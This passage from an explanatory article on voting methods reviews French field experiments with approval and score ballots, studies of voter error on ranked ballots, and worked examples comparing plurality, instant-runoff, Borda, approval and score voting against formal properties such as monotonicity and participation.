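A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins by 8 votes to A's 6 if everyone must mark one name, and by 14 to 13 if everyone must mark two. A can win only if some voters mark one name and others mark two. Brams and Sanver argue that voters' judgements about who is acceptable should take precedence over electing the Condorcet winner.

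Much of this dispute is about what an election should measure. If only rankings matter, electing different winners from the same rankings is a defect. If strength of preference matters too, rankings describe what voters want incompletely, so they shouldn't be expected to settle the result. The second position seems more reasonable, but it supports approval voting only if the line each voter draws between approving and not approving reflects their opinions. If two people both think a candidate is worth a 7 and only one approves, their ballots differ even though their opinions of the candidate don't. The theorems also don't show how often close cases arise. Saari and Van Newenhizen acknowledge that finding the most likely outcomes would require a probability model.

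### The 2002 French experiment

The first large test of how voters use approval ballots in a national political election took place during the first round of the French presidential election on 21 April 2002. *Framed Field Experiments*, a 2010 survey of such work, traces a French school of large-scale voting experiments to this one. The 2012 and 2017 studies of score ballots followed much the same design.

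Under the official rules, each voter chose one of sixteen candidates, and the top two went on to a second round. The far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly finished second behind the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, eliminating the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin.

*Election présidentielle* (Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2003) describes how the researchers set up booths and ballot boxes beside six polling stations. Five were in Orsay, a left-leaning suburb of Paris, and the sixth was the only station in Gy-les-Nonains, a right-leaning village. A week earlier, the team had written to every registered voter to explain approval voting and ask them to vote as they would if it decided the presidency. After casting an official vote, people could take a sheet with the 16 candidates' names and put a cross beside as many as they liked.

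Of the 3,346 people who voted officially, 2,597 (78 percent) took part in the experiment. Participation ranged from 92 percent in Gy to 67 percent at one Orsay polling station. Ten experimental ballots were void and 36 had no crosses, which together made up 1.8 percent of the ballots. That is about the same as the 1.9 percent of official ballots that were blank or void.

The 2,587 valid ballots had an average of 3.15 approvals:

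| Candidates approved | Ballots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 1% |
| 1 | 287 | 11% |
| 2 | 569 | 22% |
| 3 | 783 | 30% |
| 4 | 492 | 19% |
| 5 | 258 | 10% |
| 6 or more | 162 | 6% |

Most voters marked more than one name, but only 12 approved of more than half the candidates. Hardly anyone voted against a candidate by marking everyone else. Participants most often commented that they no longer had to settle on one candidate when they were hesitating between several. Laslier and Van der Straeten suggest that a typical voter marked a favourite among the candidates with a chance of winning, plus one to three others they felt close to. No candidate was approved by a majority at any of the six stations.

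### How the order changed

The gaps between candidates were smaller in approvals than in official votes. In Orsay, the centrist François Bayrou had 55 percent as many official votes as Chirac but 97 percent as many approvals. In Gy, the figures were 34 and 61 percent. This is partly because a candidate with few official votes has more voters left to gain.

The six stations did not vote like the rest of France, so Laslier and Van der Straeten weighted them to match the national first-round result as closely as possible. They also had to deal with uneven participation. At two Orsay stations, fewer people approved of Le Pen than had officially voted for him (63 against 88 at one of them), almost certainly because many of his supporters had skipped the experiment. The researchers therefore made one estimate from all six stations and another without those two. The table gives the percentage of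 voters supporting each candidate:

| Candidate | Official first round | Approval, six stations | Approval, four stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirac | 19.9 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| Le Pen | 16.9 | 25.1 | 27.4 |
| Jospin | 16.2 | 32.9 | 29.7 |
| Bayrou | 6.8 | 27.1 | 26.9 |
| Laguiller | 5.7 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| Chevènement | 5.3 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Madelin | 3.9 | 20.4 | 21.0 |

Chirac stays first in both estimates, and Jospin moves up to second. Le Pen drops to fourth in one and third in the other. Arlette Laguiller falls from fifth to ninth or eighth, and Alain Madelin rises from tenth to seventh.

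These national figures are fragile because most of the weight in each estimate falls on 364 ballots from one village, Gy. In the first estimate, Gy has 57 percent of the weight and a single Orsay station has 42 percent. In the second, Gy has 74 percent and another Orsay station has the rest, and Jospin leads Le Pen by only 2.3 percentage points. The narrowing of the gaps is better supported, since it appears in the unweighted results from both places. But those results also come from volunteers whose experimental votes had no consequences, after a campaign fought under the official rules.

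A two-level ballot also doesn't record which of the approved candidates a voter prefers. In the experiment in Gy, 51 of the 139 people who approved of Chirac also approved of Le Pen. To connect approvals with official votes, Laslier and Van der Straeten had to use a model. They gave each candidate a weight and assumed that people divided their official votes among the candidates they approved of in proportion to those weights. Using the results from Gy, they estimated weights of 1.16 for Le Pen, 1 for Chirac, 0.73 for Jospin and 0.49 for Bayrou. Of 100 people who approved of only Chirac and Bayrou, the model therefore predicts that 100 ÷ 1.49, or about 67, voted for Chirac.

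The same weights predicted 121 votes for Chirac at one Orsay station, where he received 122. They predicted only 50 for Le Pen at the station where he received 88, as one would expect if his supporters had stayed away from the experiment. A score ballot would have removed much of this guesswork, at least for voters who scored their favourite above every other candidate.

### Adding a third level

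Adding a third mark gives the −1, 0, +1 ballot, on which voters can oppose, stay neutral on or support each candidate. A candidate's total is votes for minus votes against. The political scientist Dan Felsenthal proposed this method in 1989 as "combined approval voting". Latvian parliamentary elections and straw polls in the United Nations Security Council use ballots with these three options, though with different rules for deciding the result.

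The voter with opinions of 10, 7, 4 and 0 can now mark A "for", B "neutral", and C and D "against". This separates five of the six pairs of candidates, compared with at most four on an approval ballot. Marking both B and C "neutral" also separates five. She now has to draw two lines between grades instead of one, and has six honest ways to vote instead of three, counting only ballots that use both ends of the scale. But a doubtful decision matters less, because moving B from "neutral" to "for" changes B's total by half the range of the scale, whereas any change to B's mark on an approval ballot changes it by the full range.

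Counting opposition as well as support can change the winner. Suppose that, among 100 voters, one candidate has 45 for and 40 against, while a little-known rival has 10 for and none against. Under approval voting, which counts only the votes for a candidate, the first wins by 45 to 10. With three levels (for, neutral and against), votes against are subtracted from votes for, and the rival wins by 10 to 5.

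A paper ballot can have a "for" and an "against" oval beside each name, with a blank counting as neutral. Machines that count yes-or-no ballot questions can read this layout. Voters can again make contradictory marks, but officials can handle these easily, since a vote for and a vote against the same candidate add up to 0, the same as neutral.

Laslier (2019), in *Voter autrement*, thinks ordinary voters could easily use either approval voting or longer scales in political elections.

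## Do ordinary voters understand score and approval ballots?

Understanding a ballot can mean knowing how to mark it, how officials count it, or how to use it effectively. A voter may know some of these things but not others. For example, if Maria gives her favourite candidate only a 3 on a 0 to 5 ballot, her ballot is valid, and she may know that the highest total wins, but she may not realise that a 5 would have helped her favourite more.

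Void and mismarked ballots show where voters had trouble marking them, but only when the mistake broke a rule. To find out whether voters know how the count works, researchers would have to quiz them, for instance by showing them a few completed ballots and asking who wins. It is harder to judge whether voters use a ballot well, because that depends on what they were trying to achieve. Survey questions about whether a method is "clear" don't separate these three things, and people who answer yes may be wrong.

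### The French experiment of 2007

On 22 April 2007, during the first round of the French presidential election, voters at six polling stations tried a score ballot and an approval ballot right after casting their official votes. Baujard and Igersheim (2007) ran the experiment with support from a research centre under the prime minister and describe it in *Expérimentation du vote par note et du vote par approbation*.

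They had tested the ballots a month earlier in a student canteen in Caen, where 447 of the roughly 2,000 people who had lunch that day agreed to vote. Three score ballots and four approval ballots were void. On the void approval ballots, voters had ticked names instead of circling them, though one had written "I do not approve of approval voting".

About 300 people also filled in a questionnaire, and they commonly complained that they couldn't abstain on an individual candidate. So for the April experiment, the team let voters leave a row blank on the score ballot. A blank counted as a 0 in the candidate's total, but the team tallied blanks separately. The approval ballot still had no way to abstain on a candidate.

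The April stations were in Cigné, a village in western France, Louvigny in Normandy, and Illkirch-Graffenstaden in Alsace. One to three weeks beforehand, the team sent all of the roughly 5,500 registered voters a letter with sample ballots. On the day, each participant received two ballots listing the twelve official candidates. On the first, they gave each candidate a score of 2, 1 or 0 by putting a cross in the box under that number. On the second, they circled the names of the candidates they supported.

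Of the 4,604 people who voted officially, 2,836 (61.6 percent) took part in the experiment. The rate was 73 percent in Cigné and about 60 percent in the other two places. In the 2002 experiment, which tested only approval voting, 78 percent took part. Baujard and Igersheim suggest that having to vote twice, on more complicated ballots, put some people off. If so, the results leave out some of the voters most likely to struggle with the ballots.

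### Which ballot did voters find clearer?

Participants could fill in a questionnaire on the spot or return it later, and 1,267 did. It asked whether the "principle" of each method seemed clear:

| Answer | Score, 0 to 2 | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| A little | 10.6% | 16.6% |
| Not really | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| No | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| No opinion | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Most people found both methods clear, but fewer found approval voting clear, even though its ballot is simpler. In all three places, the share answering "yes" was 11 to 13 percentage points higher for score voting. Of the 1,233 people who answered both questions, 924 gave the same answer to both, 214 found score voting clearer and 79 found approval voting clearer.

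Baujard and Igersheim think voters readily understood the different grades but weren't sure what an approval meant. Circling a name could signal enthusiasm, or only that the candidate would be tolerable. A voter could therefore know how to fill in the ballot and still be unsure which candidates to approve. Some participants also asked why they should vote for more than one candidate when only one would be elected.

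The order of the ballots may explain some of the gap. The score ballot always came first, so people were more tired when they reached the approval ballot, and perhaps puzzled to be asked about the same twelve candidates again. Baujard and Igersheim acknowledge that this order may have encouraged the preference for score voting. Giving half the voters the approval ballot first would have tested this.

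The approval ballot was also poorly worded. It told voters that they could circle several names, then warned that circling several candidates "together" would void the whole ballot. By "together", the team meant drawing a single loop around a group of names. The ballot in the booth also told voters to circle the names one by one, but the sample in the letter to Louvigny's voters left this out. A careful reader could well have thought the two instructions contradicted each other. Fargo's instruction to vote for all the names you approve of has no such warning, so the French ratings may underestimate how clear an approval ballot can be.

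Some people may call a voting method's principle unclear because they dislike the method or think it pointless. Baujard and Igersheim calculated that 93 percent of those who found score voting clear thought it could be used in official elections, compared with 33 percent of those who found it unclear. Understanding the method may also have made people more favourable to it.

Baujard and Igersheim conclude that more teaching would not make voters more favorable to approval voting, because how well informed people felt had little to do with how clear they found the methods. The evidence for this is weak. Among those who found score voting unclear, 24 percent said they had not had enough information about the experiment, compared with 5 percent of those who found it clear. The question was also about the experiment in general, so the answers can't show how much a good explanation of the ballots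 would have helped. Both methods got their lowest ratings in Louvigny, where 179 of about 500 respondents had not heard of the experiment before election day, compared with three of about 120 in Cigné.

### Mistakes on the French ballots

The ballots themselves give a different picture from the questionnaire:

| | Score, 0 to 2 | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Void | 53 (1.9%) | 23 (0.8%) |
| No support for any candidate | 45 (1.6%) | 120 (4.2%) |
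| Valid | 2,738 (96.5%) | 2,693 (95.0%) |

Voters rated the score ballot clearer but voided it more than twice as often, most likely because it required more marks. At the five stations in Louvigny and Illkirch, people who cast valid score ballots made an average of 9.9 crosses, while approval voters circled an average of 2.3 names. Each extra cross was another chance to make a mistake, and two crosses in the same row voided the entire ballot. Per mark, the score ballot was voided about half as often as the approval ballot.

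The low number of void approval ballots shows that nearly everyone who volunteered could follow the marking instructions. Baujard and Igersheim also take it as a sign that voters understood the method, but voters who thought they could support only one candidate, or who did not know how the votes were counted, would have cast valid ballots too.

Of the 4,604 official ballots, 57 (1.2 percent) were void or blank. A larger share of the score ballots were void, even without counting blank ones. However, French voters cast an official ballot by putting a slip with one candidate's name into an envelope, which leaves little room for error. The experimental voters were using a form for the first time, in an election that didn't count, under a strict rule on double marks.

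The 120 empty approval ballots are harder to explain. Some of these voters apparently liked several candidates a little but none enough to approve. Twenty-three gave only 0s and 1s on their score ballots, four times the rate among all valid score ballots. Baujard and Igersheim emphasise this group, but it is a minority. Another 84 gave at least one candidate a 2, the highest grade, so lukewarm support can't explain why they circled nobody on the approval ballot. They may have skipped the second ballot because they were tired or in a hurry, or not realised they were supposed to fill in both.

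### How the French voters used their marks

Of the valid approval ballots, 736 (27 percent) were bullet votes, meaning they approved only one candidate. Only 175 of these 736 voters did the same on the score ballot, giving one candidate a 2 and everyone else nothing. On average, the 736 gave out more than 4.4 points each. Most of them evidently saw some merit in other candidates and understood that the score ballot allowed them to show it, which suggests that most were not simply carrying over the habit of choosing one candidate.

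Their bullet votes may therefore reflect a high standard for approval, which is a legitimate way to use the ballot. Some may also have feared that circling a second name would void their vote. Voters' reasons can't be determined from the ballots alone, so a count of bullet votes is a poor measure of confusion.

On the score ballot, 149 voters (5.4 percent) gave no candidate a 2. They used only part of the scale, so they had half the influence they could have had. Another 306 voters (11 percent) never used the middle grade, as voting theory predicts for people who care only about influencing the result. The rest mixed the three grades, which makes sense if they wanted to express an opinion as well as affect the outcome.

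In Louvigny and Illkirch, voters used the new option of leaving a row blank for about 18 percent of the rows. Many gave Jean-Marie Le Pen an explicit 0 instead, although a blank had the same effect on his total. They seem to have seen a 0 as a rejection and a blank as having no opinion. Some may have known that the two counted the same and simply wanted to record their dislike, but others probably thought that a 0 did him more harm. Baujard and Igersheim did not consider the blank option a success.

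### Comparing four methods from three polls

The questionnaire asked only about score and approval voting. *Voters' self-assessed comprehension of voting methods* (Smith, 2013) combined the questionnaire's results with two American polls to compare four methods. The paper's figures for score and approval voting match those in the French report. Its figures for instant-runoff voting come from an exit poll of 1,633 voters in San Francisco in November 2005, and those for plurality voting come from a telephone poll of 1,485 US citizens in January 2009, which asked whether they had found their ballot difficult to understand.

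Smith's ranking, from most to least understandable, is score, plurality, approval and instant-runoff voting. This is the order of the first column below, which gives the share of people who chose the most favourable answer. The other columns combine the two most favourable and the two least favourable answers:

| Method | Most favourable answer | Two most favourable | Two least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
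| Score | 78.6% | 89.2% | 9.4% |
| Plurality | 73% | 87% | 10% |
| Approval | 66.9% | 83.5% | 14.4% |
| Instant runoff | 51.6% | 87.2% | 12.9% |

Score voting leads in every column, but it only barely beats plurality voting in the last one. Approval voting beats instant-runoff voting in the first column and loses to it in the other two. Smith notes that the percentage of people who had trouble contradicts the end of his ranking.

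The answers also mean different things. In San Francisco, the most favourable answer was that the voter had understood the method "perfectly well", which is a stronger claim than saying its principle is clear. Someone who was fairly confident might have said "yes" in France and chosen the second answer in San Francisco. The telephone poll asked about the whole ballot, which in America can include dozens of contests, so a voter might have found it difficult for reasons that have little to do with plurality voting, such as a badly worded referendum question.

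The groups also differed in experience. San Francisco had adopted instant-runoff voting in 2002 and spent heavily on explaining it, and most of the voters polled had already used it in 2004. The French voters were new to both methods, which makes their high ratings more impressive. But they had volunteered for the experiment and then for the questionnaire, so they were probably more interested in voting methods than most people.

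Smith warns that comparing such different polls may be dangerous, but says he makes the comparison for lack of anything better. The only sound comparison is between score and approval voting, because the same people judged both, but it comes from one experiment in which the ballots were always in the same order.

### A test with random assignment

A better way to compare ballots is to assign them at random and count the mistakes. Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, did this online with 6,290 people in Colorado, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia, in the ten days before those states' presidential primaries on 3 March 2020. A contractor recruited and paid the participants.

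Each person voted in an imaginary presidential election with candidates from several parties. About a third got a single-choice ballot, a third a ranked ballot and a third a grading ballot. The grading ballot was a score ballot on which people could give each candidate a letter grade from A, worth 4 points, to F, worth 0. Maloy and Ward also randomly varied the number of candidates. Some people saw six, including Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, while others saw those six plus a Green and a Libertarian. The software let people make the kinds of mistakes they could make on paper.

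The main question was whether a mistake would void a person's vote. On the single-choice ballot, marking two candidates voided the ballot. On the ranked ballot, a voter who ranked Michael Bloomberg first and both Sanders and Elizabeth Warren second had made a mistake, but the ballot still counted for Bloomberg. It was void only if the voter gave the highest ranking used to more than one candidate. On the grading ballot, a voter who gave Sanders both a B and a C lost only the grade for Sanders.

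The coefficients below come from logistic regressions that compare each ballot with the single-choice ballot, allowing for age, education and other characteristics. A positive number means that the problem was more common than on the single-choice ballot:

| Ballot | Void | At least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | −0.12 | 0.86 |
| Grading | −0.25 | 0.33 |

The odds of making at least one mistake were 2.4 times as high on the ranked ballot as on the single-choice ballot, and 1.4 times as high on the grading ballot. But people were no more likely to cast a void ballot on either. The difference in void ballots between ranked and single-choice voting was too close to zero to show which had more. The grading result is weak evidence that void ballots were less common than with single-choice voting. Allowing for sampling error, the results rule out a large increase on either ballot.

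The eight-candidate list led to more mistakes on both the ranked and grading ballots. With eight candidates, voters were 11 percentage points more likely to mismark a ranked ballot than a single-choice ballot.

Part of that difference comes from the software, which offered only six rankings even when there were eight candidates. A voter who wanted to put three candidates at the bottom might have ranked them all sixth, which counted as a mistake. The limit doesn't explain the whole difference, because even with only six candidates, people still made more mistakes on the ranked ballot.

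Maloy and Ward were also too strict with the grading ballot. They counted it as void if the voter gave every candidate the same grade, since it favoured no one. But the instructions allowed equal grades, and a voter who thinks all the candidates deserve a D hasn't misunderstood the ballot. Counting these ballots as valid could only have lowered the number of void ones.

No group used an approval ballot. An approval group would probably have had very few void ballots even if its members didn't understand the method, because marking two names is valid. The same applies to the grading ballot to a lesser degree, since its low rate of void ballots reflects both how well people understood it and how much of a faulty ballot officials can save.

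### Errors on real ranked ballots

Public elections provide far more data on ranked ballots than on score ballots. When Scotland switched to ranking for its local elections in 2007, the share of ballots rejected rose from 0.8 to 1.8 percent. Scotland also began electing several councillors per district that year, so ranking may not be the only cause. In Ireland, where voters have ranked candidates for a century, about 1 percent of ballots are rejected.

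The studies that Maloy and Ward review found mixed results when American jurisdictions switched to ranked ballots. The share of votes that could not be counted stayed about the same in Minneapolis and was slightly lower in San Francisco's first ranked elections than before. In Maine's two congressional districts, it fell from around 3.5 percent in 2016 to just over 2 percent in 2018, the first year of ranking. But these figures include people who left the contest blank, and many voters in a presidential year, such as 2016, mark only the top of the ballot.

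In more recent research on individual ballots, Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found that nearly 1 in 20 voters mismarks the ballot in a typical ranked contest, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study* reports. Officials reject only 0.35 percent of ballots in the first round of counting and 0.53 percent by the last, so roughly nine out of ten mismarked ballots are never rejected.

Supporters of ranked ballots object to the emphasis on errors. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates* argues that the voter's intention is clear on most ballots with an error, and that officials count these ballots as intended. It also points out that with ranking, an average of 17 percent more votes affect the final choice between the leading candidates. This increase may be a good reason to adopt ranking, but it doesn't show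 whether voters understand the ballot.

Critics sometimes claim that the discarded ballots could have changed who won. The Herbert Institute for Public Policy's *addressing increased error rates* accepts that this is possible but disputes the argument. With rejection rates of around half a percent, discarded ballots could change the winner only in a very close race.

The number of rejected ballots also depends on local law. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) notes that American jurisdictions differ in how many candidates a voter may rank and how they treat marking errors, and that these rules affect the share of ballots rejected. Two cities whose voters make the same mistakes can therefore report different rejection rates.

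Some apparent mistakes are harmless or even deliberate. A voter may rank the same candidate first, second and third to show strong support, which breaks the instructions in some places but leaves the first choice clear. Multnomah County published figures on double marks and repeated rankings in Portland, Oregon, which began using ranked ballots for city offices in November 2024. The county did not try to explain why voters marked their ballots this way, which can seldom be determined from the ballots alone.

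Under the French rules, any mark that broke the instructions voided the whole ballot. The 1.9 percent of score ballots that were void are therefore comparable to the nearly 5 percent of American ranked ballots with at least one mistake, not to the 0.53 percent that officials reject. On that basis, the French voters made fewer mistakes with scores than Americans make with rankings, which agrees with Maloy and Ward's experiment. A plausible reason is that two candidates can share a score but not usually a rank, so each ranking has to fit with all the others. The French scale also had only three levels, and a longer one might have caused more mistakes.

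### Age, education and language

The French questionnaire didn't record participants' age or education, but the San Francisco poll did. Overall, 12.9 percent of voters said they had not entirely understood instant-runoff voting, or had not understood it at all. The figure was 23.8 percent among those who had not finished high school and 10.0 percent among those with postgraduate education. It was 21.9 percent among native Chinese speakers but only 9.0 percent among native Spanish speakers, so not having English as a first language doesn't in itself predict difficulty.

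Maloy and Ward found that education had a limited effect on voting errors. When they compared grading and single-choice ballots, the odds of casting a void ballot fell by about 17 percent with each step up a five-step education scale. Education had no clear effect on how many people made at least one mistake, or on void ballots in the comparison between ranked and single-choice ballots.

Older people did better than younger ones on every measure. In the comparison of grading and single-choice ballots, a 65-year-old's odds of casting a void ballot were about 40 percent of a 35-year-old's. This is surprising, because older Americans tend to report that they understand ranked ballots less well. Perhaps they are more careful, or more willing to admit uncertainty. Younger people may also have hurried through a paid online survey in a way they wouldn't in a polling booth.

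Black and Asian participants were more likely than others to make at least one mistake. There was weak evidence that Asian participants cast more void ballots, and no clear evidence that Black participants did. Maloy and Ward point out that the list included no Black candidates. Earlier research found that Black voters cast more uncounted votes on single-choice ballots when no Black candidate was running, and that some of those votes were deliberate.

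Each regression behind these group differences pooled the people who used a grading or ranked ballot with those who used a single-choice ballot. The results can therefore show that a group made more mistakes overall, but not that grading or ranked ballots widened the gap. To find that out, Maloy and Ward would have had to test whether the effect of the ballot type differed between groups.

In studies of real elections, researchers can't tell who made each mistake because ballots are secret. In San Francisco, neighbourhoods with more Latino, elderly or less educated residents have often had more uncounted votes in ranked elections. Studies of single-choice ballots have also found more uncounted votes in areas with more Black residents or more people without a high school diploma. *More Choices, More Problems* (Cormack, 2023) examines whether double marks in New York City are concentrated in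 areas with less education, lower incomes or a different racial make-up. Such research can identify where voters need more help, but a higher number of errors in a poorer area doesn't prove that its poorer residents made them.

### Time, instructions and practice

In the French experiment, participants took no more than five minutes to fill in both ballots, a short time for judging twelve candidates twice. However, many had received the sample ballots in advance, and some arrived with theirs already completed.

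Outside elections, people generally score faster than they rank. In a 1979 study, the marketing researchers Munson and McIntyre found that ranking took three times as long as scoring. Trials at Hot or Not, a website where people rated strangers' photographs, found that giving a score out of ten was quicker than making a yes-or-no decision. This fits the French voters' sense that a grade is easier to interpret than an approval. But a voter may need to remember what a candidate stands for, whereas people can judge a photograph at a glance. Approval voters can also leave unwanted candidates unmarked, which saves time on a long ballot.

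The Center for Civic Design's *What we've learned about designing for new voting methods* summarises tests in which people marked sample city council ballots using ranking, approval and cumulative voting (in which each voter divides several votes among the candidates). Participants expected to make as many marks as there were seats to fill. Both ranking and approval voting conflict with that expectation, but the researchers found ranking easier to explain, probably because it keeps the single first choice voters are used to, while approval voting drops the rule that they may choose only one candidate. Some participants also felt that voting for one candidate was more legitimate and made them consider their choice more carefully.

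People in these tests first wanted to know how to mark the ballot, and many became interested in the details of the count only after the election. Someone can therefore use a method several times without knowing how it picks the winner. Score and approval voting have an advantage here because the count is simple addition, though the French voters' use of 0s and blanks suggests that the rule for blanks needs explaining.

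The Center for Civic Design also found that people with an unfamiliar ballot preferred fuller instructions to minimal ones. Before New York City's first ranked election, voters had to read several explanations before they felt confident. The city responded with material of different lengths, so people could start with a sentence or two and then read more detail. St. Louis Park, Minnesota, aimed to mention ranked ballots in its public information every month before it started using them.

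Practice may help too. In Maloy and Ward's experiment, some people had voted in a mock Democratic primary, using a different type of ballot, before the main election. In the comparison of grading and single-choice ballots, their odds of casting a void ballot were 43 percent lower than those of people voting for the first time in the experiment. However, they had chosen to take part in the primary, so greater interest in politics may explain the difference.

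In the design tests, numbers or other writing inside the spaces that voters fill in caused confusion, whatever the voting method. This matters particularly for score ballots, because they need numbers somewhere and printing them inside the ovals is an obvious way to save room. The French ballot of 2007 avoided the problem by putting 2, 1 and 0 at the top of the columns and leaving the boxes below empty.

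## Why can the same voters elect different winners under different ballots?

Voting methods differ in what voters can record and in how much of it officials use in the count. Take 100 voters and three candidates: L on the left, C in the centre and R on the right. The voters' honest scores from 0 to 10 are:

| Voters | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
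| 17 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If everyone votes in line with these opinions, without exaggerating for tactical reasons, each of the three candidates wins under at least one method:

| Method | L | C | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 25 | 35 | L |
| Instant runoff, last round | 48 | out | 52 | R |
| Borda count | 88 | 125 | 87 | C |
| Approval, if voters approve from 5 up | 40 | 100 | 35 | C |
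| Score, total | 432 | 700 | 418 | C |

On a single-choice ballot, the 75 voters who think C is worth a 6 cannot show it. Ranked ballots record that C is everyone's first or second choice, but in an instant-runoff count officials eliminate C before they look at those second choices. Eight of C's ballots then go to L and 17 to R, so R wins. In head-to-head comparisons, C beats L by 60 to 40 and R by 65 to 35, which makes C the Condorcet winner.

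The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that such examples are easy to find. In another example, from Saari and Van Newenhizen, 15 voters would elect A under plurality voting and B in an instant runoff, by 9 to 6, although C is the Condorcet winner. The American Statistical Association's *How should we count the votes?* uses the same pattern of rankings for a panel of figure-skating judges. Researchers have used simulations to study how often methods disagree in practice.

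C's win on scores depends on how highly the supporters of L and R rate C. If those 75 voters gave C a 2 instead of a 6, C's total would fall to 400 and L would win with 432. L would also win on approval, with 40 approvals to R's 35 and C's 25. Nobody's ranking would have changed, so C would still be the Condorcet winner and R would still win the instant runoff. Score voting distinguishes a centre candidate most people find acceptable from one they merely dislike less than the other side's candidate.

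### Should a majority favourite always win?

Nobody in that election is the favourite of more than half the voters. The main objection to score voting arises when somebody is:

| Voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 8 |
| 49 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 510 | 898 |

A is the majority favourite, but B easily wins under score voting. A's 51 supporters each score A 2 points above B, for a total of 102 points, while B's 49 supporters each score B 10 points above A, for a total of 490. B also wins under approval voting, by 100 votes to 51, if everyone approves the candidates they score 5 or higher. Plurality and instant-runoff voting would both elect A.

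Critics call this a fault because, with two candidates, majority rule gives every voter the same say. The 51 voters who prefer A lose because they rated B generously. Critics can also cite a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. It shows that, with two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, always gives a result (which may be a tie), and lets any change of mind in a candidate's favour break a tie. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) gives a short proof. If equal numbers prefer A and B, such a rule has to declare a tie, since otherwise swapping the candidates' names would reverse the result without changing the numbers. Adding supporters of A then has to make A the winner.

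May assumed, however, that voters report only which candidate they prefer, and he conceded in a footnote that "The realism of this condition may be questioned." Score voters report more than that, so his theorem doesn't apply to score voting.

Another argument for majority rule is Condorcet's jury theorem. If one of two options is correct and each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing it, a large majority is almost certain to be right. This argument fits a verdict of guilty or not guilty better than an election, where voters may want different things without any of them being mistaken.

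Defenders of score voting see B's victory as a merit because the 51 lose little when B wins, while the 49 would lose a great deal if A won. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the problem of intensity. He asked whether an apathetic majority should be able to override a minority that cares much more, but he proposed no rule to prevent it.

Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation*, give a smaller case with three voters:

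| Voter | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 |
| Second | 8 | 7 |
| Third | 1 | 10 |

A majority prefers x, but Rolland and colleagues consider y the better compromise. Candidate y has the higher total and is also ahead at every position when each candidate's scores are sorted from best to worst, with 10, 7 and 5 against 8, 6 and 1 for x. Balinski and Laraki use the term "domination paradox" for cases where majority rule rejects such a candidate. They show that it could happen with real grades from a poll before the 2012 French presidential election, in which François Hollande's grades were better than Nicolas Sarkozy's at every level. The same grades could have come from an electorate in which 60 percent preferred Sarkozy and 26 percent preferred Hollande. Hollande actually won both the poll and the election.

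A milder case occurred in 2015, when six judges at Université Paris-Dauphine graded candidates for doctoral fellowships. Two candidates each received one Very Good, four Goods and one Passable. Two judges graded the first candidate one step higher than the second, one judge graded the second two steps higher, and the other three graded them equally. The first candidate wins under majority rule, but the two tie under score voting if the steps between grades are equal.

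The defence of B is convincing when the majority scores B at 8, but B would still win by 541 to 510 if the 51 gave B only a 1. The two camps would then dislike each other's candidates almost equally, and a one-point difference in how they use the scale would override the majority. Strong feelings also don't always mean that a voter has more at stake, since some people are simply more partisan.

Smith answers that a majority can always elect its favourite. If the 51 give A a 10 and B a 0, A wins by 510 to 490. The same is true of approval voting. But this helps only a majority whose members know they need to vote this way, and A's supporters get a worse result if they report an honest 8.

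### Monotonicity, participation and independence

Theorists often compare voting methods by asking whether they satisfy certain formal properties.

A method is monotonic if raising a candidate on some ballots, with no other change, can never make that candidate lose. Under plurality, approval and score voting, extra support increases the candidate's total and no one else's. In a Borda count, a candidate who moves up gains points and the rivals below lose them. Instant-runoff voting isn't monotonic, because extra support for the leader can change who goes out first:

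| Ranking | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 38 | 46 |
| Y, Z, X | 34 | 26 |
| Z, X, Y | 28 | 28 |

At first, Z is eliminated, all 28 of Z's ballots go to X, and X beats Y by 66 to 34. Then eight of Y's supporters move X from last place to first, which makes X lose. Y is now eliminated instead of Z, all 26 of Y's remaining ballots go to Z, and Z beats X by 54 to 46.

A method satisfies participation if voters can never get a worse result by casting honest ballots than by staying at home. When the highest total wins, an honest ballot adds at least as many points to a preferred candidate as to a less preferred rival, so it can't change the winner from the first to the second. Score, approval and plurality voting and the Borda count therefore satisfy participation. Instant-runoff voting fails, as in the 100-voter election. If 16 of L's 40 supporters had stayed at home,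 L would have had 24 first choices, C 25 and R 35. L would have been eliminated, and C would have beaten R by 49 to 35. By voting, those 16 supporters made R win instead of C, though they had given R a 0 and C a 6. Methods designed to always elect a Condorcet winner can also fail this test.

Score voting keeps this property only if officials compare total scores instead of averages, or if every voter scores every candidate. Suppose 100 voters score A, for an average of 6, and only ten of them also score B, for an average of 5.9. A new voter who slightly prefers A gives A a 9 and B an 8. A's average rises to 6.03, but B's rises to 6.09, so B wins.

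Independence of losing candidates means the winner doesn't change when a loser drops out. In the 100-voter election, L wins under plurality voting, but both losers are spoilers. L would lose to C by 60 to 40 without R, and to R by 52 to 48 without C. R wins under instant-runoff voting, but would lose to C by 65 to 35 if L withdrew. On a score or approval ballot, each candidate's total comes only from that candidate's own marks. If R withdraws and the marks for C and L stay the same, C still has 700 points and L still has 432.

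| Method | Monotonic | Participation | Independent of losers | Always elects a majority favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Instant runoff | no | no | no | yes |
| Borda count | yes | yes | no | no |
| Approval | yes | yes | if marks stay the same | no |
| Score, by total | yes | yes | if scores stay the same | no |

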